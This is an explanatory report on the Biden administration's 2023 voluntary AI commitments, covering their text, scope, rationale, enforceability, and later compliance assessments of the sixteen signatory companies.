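# The Biden White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023: why they were voluntary, and what followed

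## What the companies promised in 2023

The 2023 commitments are eight voluntary pledges about artificial intelligence that the Biden administration obtained from leading technology companies. Seven companies made the pledges on July 21, 2023, eight more companies joined on September 12, and Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges cover generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and label AI-made pictures and recordings. Breaking a pledge carried no penalty, and officials described the pledges as a first step toward binding law. The text has a July version and a September version, and a company's duties for a given model can depend on which one it signed.

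### Sixteen signatories in three rounds

The White House was discussing these subjects with the companies by April 2023, when Anne Neuberger, its chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms to discuss the security risks of their tools. She also urged them to consider watermarking, which means building a hidden mark into AI-made content, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

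On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) listed three topics in its account of the meeting: openness toward policymakers and the public, ways to evaluate and verify the safety of AI systems, and protection of those systems from attackers. The executives committed only to further talks in May, but the July pledges covered all three topics.

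The text took shape over the next eleven weeks. According to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House's fact sheet for the July 21 announcement, the White House hosted a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request, and the administration consulted twenty other governments on the pledges, including the UK, Japan, India and Brazil. The seven companies that day were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection, the least known, was a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought these seven were most of the organizations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems (CNAS, 2023).

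The September group was more mixed. It consisted of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Cohere and Stability AI build their own models, but Nvidia is primarily a chipmaker, Palantir sells data-analysis software and Scale AI prepares training data for others. Apple signed last and alone, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (July 26, 2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Apple had by then launched Apple Intelligence, its own set of AI features.

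### Safety, security and trust

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which the White House published in July, sorts eight pledges under three headings, with two pledges under safety.

The first is to red-team. Red-teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm; a tester might pose as a would-be poisoner and try to coax a recipe out of a chatbot. Companies promised to do this with their own staff and with independent experts, for every major public release of a new model within the pledges' scope. They were to give "significant attention" to five areas:

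- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- hacking ability
- the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal harms such as discrimination

The pledges contain no explicit link between red-teaming results and the decision to release a model, as Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research centre GovAI. The preamble does include a general duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public. But a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaching the first pledge as written.

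The second safety pledge is to share information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Its most concrete requirement is to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. The pledge does not specify how much information companies must share through such a forum.

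Security also has two pledges. The first is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so stealing them is in effect stealing the product. The companies agreed to limit access to employees whose jobs require it, run a program for detecting insider threats, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. The pledge covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta, which had let the public download some of its most advanced models, could continue to do so. Ee and O'Brien found no guidance in the text on when a company should publish weights. The second pledge is to reward outsiders who find flaws. A company can set up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of unsafe behavior, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty program.

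The remaining four pledges concern trust. In one, the companies promised to develop watermarks or provenance data (a record, attached to a file, of where it came from) for AI-made audio and images, along with tools for checking whether content came from their own systems. The watermark or data must identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The pledge does not cover text or content that is easy to tell from reality, such as the default voice of a digital assistant.

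The companies also promised to publish a transparency report, which the industry often calls a model card or system card, for each significant new release within scope. The report should describe the model's abilities, its safety evaluations, the limitations that affect appropriate use, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing done before deployment. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.

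The last two pledges are much looser. Companies agree to "prioritize research" on societal risks and "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. They also agree to support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and to help students, workers and citizens learn about the technology.

Biden called the pledges "real" and "concrete" when he announced them, according to the White House transcript. That description fits some of them. An outsider can find out whether a bug bounty exists or whether a company has published a report, and an auditor with access to the company could establish who can open the files that hold the model weights. But the pledge to prioritize research gives no way to tell when a company has failed to keep it. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the signatories' compliance, first had to turn the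 eight pledges into thirty yes-or-no criteria of their own, and they single out the research pledge as the clearest case of vagueness.

The firmer pledges also have weaknesses. The text sets no deadlines. The labelling duty covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, so a company that is slow to develop one also delays the duty. The standard for the insider-threat program is whatever protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets.

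The fact sheet described broader commitments than the companies had agreed to in the text. It said companies would test "their AI systems before their release", without limiting which systems, and that users would learn when "content" was AI-generated, without an exception for writing.

### How long the pledges last and which models they cover

In the one-sentence duration clause, the companies state that they "intend" the commitments to stay in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". There is no expiry date or procedure for withdrawing. The clause also does not specify whose regulations count (federal, state or foreign), how close a match "substantially" requires, or who decides.

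Some signatories still treated the pledges as in effect. Anthropic (2024) listed them among its voluntary commitments that November. In an email reply that the Brennan Center (2025) published, Amazon wrote that it continued to invest in AI safety and security in line with them. Wang and colleagues note that the later repeal of Executive Order 14110, which had built on the pledges, did not cancel them.

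The more important difference between the two versions is in the scope clause. In both, a commitment that mentions particular models applies only to some of them. In July these were generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the clause listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model had to surpass. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September text for the second group of companies, instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced model that the same company has produced.

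Five of the eight pledges contain the words "in scope" or "within scope": those on red-teaming, protection of weights, bounties, labelling and transparency reports. The pledges on information sharing, research and society's challenges do not. The scope limit therefore applies to nearly all of the document's concrete promises but not to its vaguest ones.

Suppose a company releases a model that beats its own previous best but is weaker than GPT-4. Under the July text the five model-specific pledges do not apply, and the company owes the public no red-teaming and no report. Under the September text all five apply. The two versions agree on the easier cases:

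| New model | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than every existing model | In scope | In scope |
| Stronger than the company's own best, weaker than GPT-4 | Out of scope | In scope |
| Weaker than the company's own best | Out of scope | Out of scope |

On November 22, 2023, Inflection announced that it had finished training Inflection-2, a language model that fits the middle row. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) describes the model as substantially more capable than its predecessor and as the second most capable in the world. The company claimed that the model had overtaken PaLM 2 and Claude 2 and trailed only GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder says his latest LLM Inflection-2 is the second best*. By the company's own account of the model's strength, the model-specific pledges it had signed in July did not cover Inflection-2. The September wording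 would have covered it. Inflection may well have tested the model thoroughly anyway.

The word "current" in the July clause is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the frontier as of July 2023 or to the frontier when a new model is released. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, took the pledges to cover only "the next generation" of models. If the frontier is fixed at GPT-4 and its contemporaries, the clause covers almost any serious later model and does little more than exempt products already on the market. If the frontier moves, the clause covers only models that take the overall lead, so a company that always comes second never has to produce a report.

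In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI treated its image generator DALL-E 3 as within the scope of its commitments. This does not settle the point, because DALL-E 3 would have been in scope on any reading. It succeeded DALL-E 2, which was both OpenAI's own earlier model and the image benchmark in the July clause.

The September clause also has a gap. It compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whether or not the company has released it. Read literally, the clause means a company that keeps a stronger model in-house could release a weaker one without triggering the model-specific pledges.

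### Which text binds which company

The September version widened the scope but loosened some of the duties. Its introduction adds that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and that each should manage risk according to what its systems can do. Companies now need to address the five red-teaming areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing must also be "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company writes many of its own contracts, so a confidentiality clause with a customer might give it a reason to keep a finding private. The other six pledges are the same in both versions.

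The changes were probably made to suit the second group of companies. Few of the eight were about to overtake GPT-4, so the July clause would have left most of them with no model-specific duties. But an unqualified duty to test for weapons risks would have made little sense for a company that hardly builds models. The revised commitments still fit the group poorly. Wang and colleagues observe that it is odd to ask for tighter security for model weights from companies that largely do not develop models.

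There is no sign that the first seven companies moved to the September wording. When the White House announced the second round, it attributed the new commitments only to the eight new companies and did not mention the others re-signing. In November 2025, OpenAI's page on the pledges, *Moving AI governance forward*, still carried the July scope clause, which names GPT-4 and Claude 2. Anthropic lists the pledges without indicating which version it means. One or more companies may have switched without announcing it, but each group probably remained under the text it had signed. If so, the companies that built the strongest models had the firmer wording but could, at least on paper, avoid it more easily.

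Apple probably accepted the September text, which was the more recent version by then, but the White House announced only that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments".

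## Why the administration took pledges instead of binding rules

Officials who announced the 2023 commitments also said that the country needed binding law on AI, sometimes in the same interview. No single official set out the whole case for taking pledges first. Pieced together from speeches, press calls and podcasts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is developing faster than Congress and the federal agencies can write rules for it.
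2. The executive branch does not have the authority to impose the duties it wants, and only Congress can grant it.
3. The companies understand the technology better than the government does, so the government has to work with them.
4. The pledges will lead to binding rules and will not replace them.
5. So the government should take pledges now and pursue legislation at the same time.

In the summer of 2023, officials were already arguing that pledges were faster than binding rules, that the administration lacked the authority to impose such rules, and that rules would come later. The record is more mixed for the argument that they knew too little to write binding rules, because its fullest version dates from an interview in June 2024.

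### Speed

The voluntary approach arose partly from concern that regulation might move too slowly for the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, disclosed the plan about six weeks before the announcement, telling the podcast Pod Save America that leading companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", Bloomberg Law reported. In July, he told Axios that one lesson of social media was to move fast, because "we cannot chase this technology" (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*).

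Biden's chief of staff used the history of social media to argue for haste, but Biden used it to argue for legislation. He said on June 20 that social media had shown the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023), and he repeated the point when he announced the pledges a month later. Both times he then called for a privacy law that would limit the collection of personal data and ban advertising targeted at children.

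Officials later also stressed speed. In October, Zients recalled Biden telling his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). The following June, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that at "typical government speed" the administration would have been "left in the dust". Both men were speaking in hindsight, but the Pod Save America interview shows that speed was a consideration from early on.

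*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, reports that in May 2023 the White House told the four chief executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern the industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to. When critics called the result toothless, officials answered that it was what was possible in a month. It actually took eleven weeks, which was still quick compared with the European Union's AI Act, unfinished that October after more than two years of work.

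Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, defended the pledges in a statement that ITIF published. They argued that soft law, meaning standards that no court enforces, "can be created and refined much faster" than statutes and regulations. The September text is some evidence for this, since the White House revised the pledges in under eight weeks. But a government can make only the changes that companies will agree to, and this revision loosened some of the duties. It also apparently applied only to the new signatories.

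The argument from speed also gives no reason to expect companies to keep their word before binding rules are in place. The evening before the May meeting, a reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given Silicon Valley's history with social media. The official did not answer yes or no, but said that AI would "demand responsible behavior from all parties" and that the companies had an important responsibility, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023).

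Some countries can make binding law quickly. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that China had already released rules for generative AI by late July. But the Chinese government does not have to get a bill through a divided legislature, so the obstacle to speed in Washington was probably Congress.

### Missing authority and a divided Congress

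Zients told Axios that legislation was necessary to bring experts into government, give regulators authority over the private sector, and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". With the last point, he conceded a weakness of the pledges, which no one could count on to last if the goodwill behind them faded.

The government's main gap in authority was over companies' conduct before any harm occurred. Many of the harms people feared were already illegal, as Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, pointed out two days before the announcement. In the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud, and that four federal agencies had recently issued a joint reminder of this.

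Buchanan gave specifics a year later, saying that the government could not compel companies to tell the public where their training data came from, mandate watermarks, or require more secure AI systems. The 2023 commitments cover both labelling and security, so by his account the pledges addressed matters that the executive branch could not regulate by order. He gave this explanation after the fact, however, and Executive Order 14110 complicates the general claim, because the administration used the Defense Production Act as authority for some reporting duties three months after the July announcement.

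In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), Michael Depp complained that the administration's work on AI had consisted mostly of nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, but he was among the outsiders who accepted that going further would take congressional action.

Congress had little ready to pass. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and the main proposals in mid-2023 were at an early stage:

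- Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer had promised a comprehensive framework for AI in the "coming months" but had not yet introduced a bill.
- Representative Ted Lieu had introduced a bipartisan House bill in June to create a commission that would review and recommend AI regulations, according to Brookings' *California congressman Ted Lieu talks about the state of AI governance*.
- Senator Amy Klobuchar was leading legislation on AI-generated disinformation in elections.

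Neither Lieu's commission nor Klobuchar's election measures would by themselves have made a company test a new model or guard its weights.

Senators were still learning the subject. Prabhakar had recently spoken at a classified briefing that more than half the Senate attended, and she said she could not identify a questioner's party by the question. Schumer's Senate AI Working Group held nine "Insight Forums" in the fall, on topics from the workforce to national security. Senators met technology executives behind closed doors on September 13, the day after the second group of companies signed (Ordoñez, 2023, *These tech giants are at the White House today*). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said at Aspen that he appreciated Congress "taking their time to get up to speed".

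The White House could also learn from a recent failure in Congress. In 2022 Congress came close to passing a national privacy law, but Republicans wanted it to override California's law, and several California Democrats, including House speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected. The White House chose not to press the issue, and the bill failed. The profile of Reed presents this as the moment when the center of technology policy moved from Congress to the White House. That is a journalist's interpretation, though Tim Wu, who had worked on competition policy in the White House, called Reed "a legislative realist" about the episode.

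Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, defended the pledges by pointing to the same political facts. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023), she argued that with party politics blocking legislation, the pledges "may well be the strongest possible steps" toward accountability. She also made a legal point that officials had not stressed. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, ruling that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. A law forcing AI companies to open their data and models might be struck down for the same reason, while voluntary disclosure avoids the problem.

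This argument is strongest against mandatory public disclosure and much weaker against a duty to test a model or secure its weights. It is also a problem for the administration's larger plan, because a future transparency statute would face the same lawsuits that Nonnecke expected the pledges to avoid.

### Knowledge

At Aspen, Prabhakar said "we actually don't have tools and methods today" to know when a model is safe and effective. She added that it was not yet clear what it would mean to regulate the core technology, as distinct from its uses. An unnamed official had said in May that the government needed "companies and innovators to be our partners".

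In 2024, Buchanan argued that nuclear power and space flight grew out of government programs, while modern AI came from the private sector. That raised the question of how the government and the companies should relate to each other, and the White House invited the chief executives in to work on an answer.

Officials needed to talk to the companies, but that does not explain why the outcome had to be voluntary. In the Associated Press' *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), Prabhakar compared AI to medicine. Before clinical trials, she said, someone could sell a powder that might cure a patient or kill one, and AI now had to make the same journey as medicine. But private companies develop most drugs too, and regulators still require trials before the drugs can be sold. Too little was known about AI safety for anyone to define a passing standard for models,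 but a statute could still have required companies to red-team their models and report what they found.

Other critics objected to the influence this partnership gave the companies. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, said in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* that corporate leaders should take part in the conversation but "should not be leading" it, because they have a financial stake. The White House was also meeting civil rights and union leaders at the time, but the pledges required only the companies' agreement.

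Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the vagueness of the text might reflect what the companies were willing to accept. "We really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies," she said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. Her suspicion fits the later account that Reed's office drafted the document around what the firms might agree to. Despite her published defense, Nonnecke also had doubts, telling Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded".

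### A bridge to law, or a substitute for it

In the July document the White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Biden said that day that managing the risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" and named Schumer and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries as allies, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In September the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). This wording is less specific than "binding obligations", because government action also includes executive orders, and the administration was already drafting one.

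Officials did not claim that the pledges were enough. In August 2023, Prabhakar said the market limits how far companies can go "with every good intention in the world", and that both the executive branch and Congress still had to do their part. In January 2024, on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, White House economic adviser Elizabeth Kelly described a sequence that began with principles and voluntary commitments and moved on to "every tool in our toolkit". She was speaking after the executive order, when it was easier to present the steps as a plan.

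The weak point of the bridge argument is that the pledges might have made legislation less likely. Axios reported in the week after the announcement that companies had for years made voluntary promises to head off bills they disliked. Lawmakers of both parties had watched bills on political advertising and online privacy die this way. Klobuchar had fought for one such bill, the Honest Ads Act, on disclosure of online political advertising, before the platforms introduced their own transparency measures. Morrison Foerster told clients that the pledges might "perhaps forestall regulation", since Congress would feel less need to hurry if companies were behaving well.

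In public, at least, several senators responded to the pledges by saying that Congress still had to act. Ed Markey called it essential that Congress take further legislative action "before it's too late". Richard Blumenthal called the pledges a sound start but "insufficient without new laws". Klobuchar said Congress needed to act, and Mark Warner urged the administration to extend the pledges to more products while accepting that responsibility lay with Congress. The pledges may still have made other members feel less urgency. Buchanan said in June 2024 that few AI bills had moved, but he attributed this to a crowded agenda, including Ukraine funding and the fight over the House speakership, and he had an obvious reason not to blame the pledges.

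The two defenses of the voluntary route also differed on whether binding law should follow. Officials presented the pledges as a way to reach it. Castro and Omaar were content to stop at soft law, and wanted the administration to encourage the European Union to follow the American lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the AI Act.

Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, worried less about a lack of rules than about whose interests the rules would serve. He told NPR that established companies can shape such agreements to suit themselves, while newcomers have no say. This objection is weak against the July text alone, under which a start-up with a model weaker than GPT-4 had no obligations. It is stronger if the pledges become the template for a law. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, reported that some smaller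 competitors feared this because the cost of compliance could push them out. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a licensing regime for highly capable models. Kelly later acknowledged a related danger, that training costs of over $100 million could entrench "a couple of big players", although she was not discussing the pledges.

### Guesses about motive

Bender could imagine a less flattering explanation, that a White House blocked by a split Congress had turned to the companies because "they want to look like they're doing something". The Washington Times (2023) similarly said in a news report that the administration wanted "to be seen taking action" while Congress debated.

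Bender presented this as a guess. Her explanation and the officials' own case both start from the fact that the president could not get a law quickly. An administration that sincerely wanted a stopgap and one that mainly wanted a good headline would both have invited the seven companies to the White House in July, so the event is poor evidence for either view.

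## Accountability without verification

Officials who presented the 2023 commitments spoke of holding companies accountable, by which they meant three different things: publicity, where a company tells the public what it is doing; verification, where someone other than the company checks; and enforcement, where a broken promise leads to a penalty or order. The commitments provided for some publicity but no verification or enforcement, although lawyers saw one way an existing law might apply to a company that broke its promises.

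### What officials said about holding companies to their word

Jeff Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the pledges, but NPR reported that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold companies to account if they fell short. The one concrete example of outside testing was an event at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas that August, where some of the companies, including Google and OpenAI, would open their systems to testers. Beyond that, it was unclear who the outside testers would be or how they would be chosen.

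Eleven months later, Ben Buchanan described accountability that relied more on public attention. The host of the Washington AI Network podcast asked him whether companies sent their transparency reports to the White House first. He said no, because the pledges were "commitments to the public as well as to the president". She objected that people do not even read their privacy settings. Buchanan replied that the reports on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude had drawn more attention than privacy settings do, and that "everyone can hold the companies accountable for living up to their word".

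Readers can see whether a company has published a report and can complain if it is thin, but they cannot tell whether the company ran the tests as described or left out a bad result. Buchanan seems to have recognized this gap, since he went on to say that the executive order used the Defense Production Act to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests".

Of the eight commitments, only the transparency-report pledge requires a company to publish an account of what it did. For the other seven, neither version of the text names an auditor, sets a deadline, defines a measure of success, prescribes a format for progress reports or attaches a penalty. A company that promised red-teaming could therefore use two testers or two hundred without having to explain the number.

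### The Federal Trade Commission

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out to its clients that the announcement had no enforcement terms, but that making the pledges public could itself expose the companies to legal risk. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated some broken public promises as violations. Nonnecke gave this as the first of her reasons for defending the pledges. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, went further and called the pledges enforceable by the FTC in its post *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*.

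The FTC's test for deception has three parts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026): a company says, omits or does something, this would probably mislead a reasonable consumer, and the misleading point is material. A case over the 2023 commitments would run roughly like this:

1. A company promises in public to do something, such as have independent experts red-team its major new models.
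2. The FTC investigates and finds that the company did not do it. The agency can demand internal documents, so this step would supply the verification that the pledges lack.
3. The FTC shows that the promise was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, who would have believed that the testing took place.
4. It shows that the promise was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or used.
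5. It obtains an order or a settlement against the company for deceiving consumers.

The violation would be the deception, so a company could break a pledge without breaking the law. The looser pledges, such as the one to prioritize research, would probably fail at the second step. The security pledges might fail at the fourth, because few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's insider-threat program.

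The FTC took a broad view of where a company can make a binding promise. It warned firms that sell access to their models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. But the precedents it cited were more straightforward cases, in which GoodRx and BetterHelp had promised to keep people's information confidential and then allegedly disclosed it for targeted advertising. The FTC can enforce a promise to customers about their own data much more easily than a promise to the White House about testing.

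There is no sign that the FTC brought a case over the 2023 commitments. Its AI cases have mostly concerned sales claims. Under Biden, its Operation AI Comply pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases filed since April 2025, all concerning allegedly deceptive marketing related to AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan seeks to limit legal theories that might impede AI innovation, but Holland & Knight (2026) reads it as preserving the FTC's power over deceptive commercial practices.

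In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that steer their AI systems' answers toward undisclosed objectives. It reasoned that AI companies promise consumers accuracy, partly by implication, and deceive them by distorting the output. If an implied promise can support a case, explicit public promises such as the 2023 commitments presumably can too. But the proposal covers the accuracy of answers, not companies' safety testing.

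### Scoring the signatories

With no official check, researchers had to work from what the companies published. Wang and colleagues did the most thorough assessment. They drew up thirty yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per pledge, with wording taken directly from the pledges. They applied these to all sixteen signatories, for a total of 480 judgments. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had released by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

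Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480. The whole team then discussed the other 117. A main source of disagreement was the wording of the pledges, which left room for different views of what each company had to do.

In the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, the average score was 53.3%. (The abstracts of different copies give 52%, 53% or 54%.) OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each pledge varied even more:

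| Pledge | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Transparency reports | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two companies showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
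| Red-teaming | 35% | Two companies covered every listed risk area |
| Society's challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protection of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that covered every red-teaming area. They were also the two that shared information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

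The paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score for model weights. A table in the longer version by Wang and colleagues gives Palantir full marks, which raises the model weights average to 23%, but the text lists it among the eleven companies with zero. The zero is probably right because, also according to the text, no company earned full marks. Correcting the table would lower the overall average to about 52.7%.

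A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The study therefore treats a company's silence as failure, even though seven of the eight pledges did not require companies to publish anything about their compliance. The scores measure disclosure, and reflect conduct only to the extent that companies disclose what they do.

Companies may be prudent to say nothing about how they protect model weights, since details of their defenses could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they note that each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk program, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. These disclosures show that companies can say something about their security without compromising it, so caution is a weak excuse for publishing nothing.

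The scores can also be too generous. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Every indicator counts equally toward a company's total. Transparency reports account for seven of the thirty points and the protection of model weights for three, so a company that writes good reports can do well overall with little evidence of work on security.

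### What companies and reporters said

In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies for evidence that they had kept the White House pledges and a separate accord on AI and elections, which 27 technology companies had signed that February. Its published review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), graded only the elections accord. Twelve of the 27 signers answered the request. Across this request and two earlier opportunities to report, companies addressed on average about two-thirds of the accord's eight commitments.

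The Brennan Center accepted what companies wrote as truthful without checking it, according to the methodological appendix to its review, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It also rated commitments "not met" when a company submitted no report, which accounted for about 65% of those ratings. The reviewers criticized the accord for having no independent audit or agreed metrics, and both criticisms apply equally to the White House pledges.

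The center also published the emails it received, several of which discuss the White House pledges. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, cited invisible watermarks in the company's image and video models. Google and OpenAI sent long lists of actions arranged by pledge. Palantir wrote that most of the commitments were meant for developers of foundation models, which was not its main business, and that it had followed their "spirit". Microsoft answered only about elections, although the center had asked about both sets of promises.

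Inflection's reply shows that a score can differ greatly from a company's practice. Wang and colleagues had given it zero for protecting model weights. In January 2025, about two weeks after their cut-off, Inflection told the center that it encrypted its weights and allowed only staff with additional background checks to handle them. If this is true, Inflection scored zero because it hadn't disclosed its protections. It also received full marks for labelling, presumably because it made no image or audio models, though it told the center that it had no formal watermarking system yet.

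Some companies also graded themselves more generously than outsiders did. Meta counted its publications about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues required more than public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty program without specifying that the program covered its AI systems.

Reporters had found a similar pattern in the summer of 2024. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter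 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five red-teaming areas. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and Transformer treated this as a breach. A few months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same pledge. OpenAI may have changed its program in between, but the pledge's wording can support either verdict. Stein-Perlman said that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, had a more basic complaint about red-teaming, that "we don't actually know the results". That November, Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that companies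 said they were working to fulfill the pledges, while former employees and board members were taking their warnings to lawmakers.

Donald Trump's election that month raised the question of whether companies would keep promises they had made to Biden. FedScoop asked all sixteen for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia said plainly that their position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the government, and the article includes no answer from the other seven. These replies are a poor guide to conduct, since the three companies that reaffirmed the pledges all scored 50% or less in the later study, while Anthropic and Microsoft were among its top four.

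The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped separate voluntary promises to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The 2023 commitments did not include a promise to pause.

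### Whether the pledges changed anything

After July 2023, companies took many steps that fit the pledges. Google extended its watermarking tool from images and audio to text and video. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists set up a $10 million fund for AI safety research, which had awarded over $3 million by early 2025. OpenAI gave the American and British safety institutes early access to a version of its o1 model.

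It is much harder to show that the pledges caused any of this. The best evidence is that Google published an update on its progress in 2023 and Salesforce published one in the fall of 2024. Neither would have had much reason to do so without the pledges. The Frontier Model Forum also matched what its founders had just promised, but they must have planned it before the pledges were announced, perhaps during the talks with the White House.

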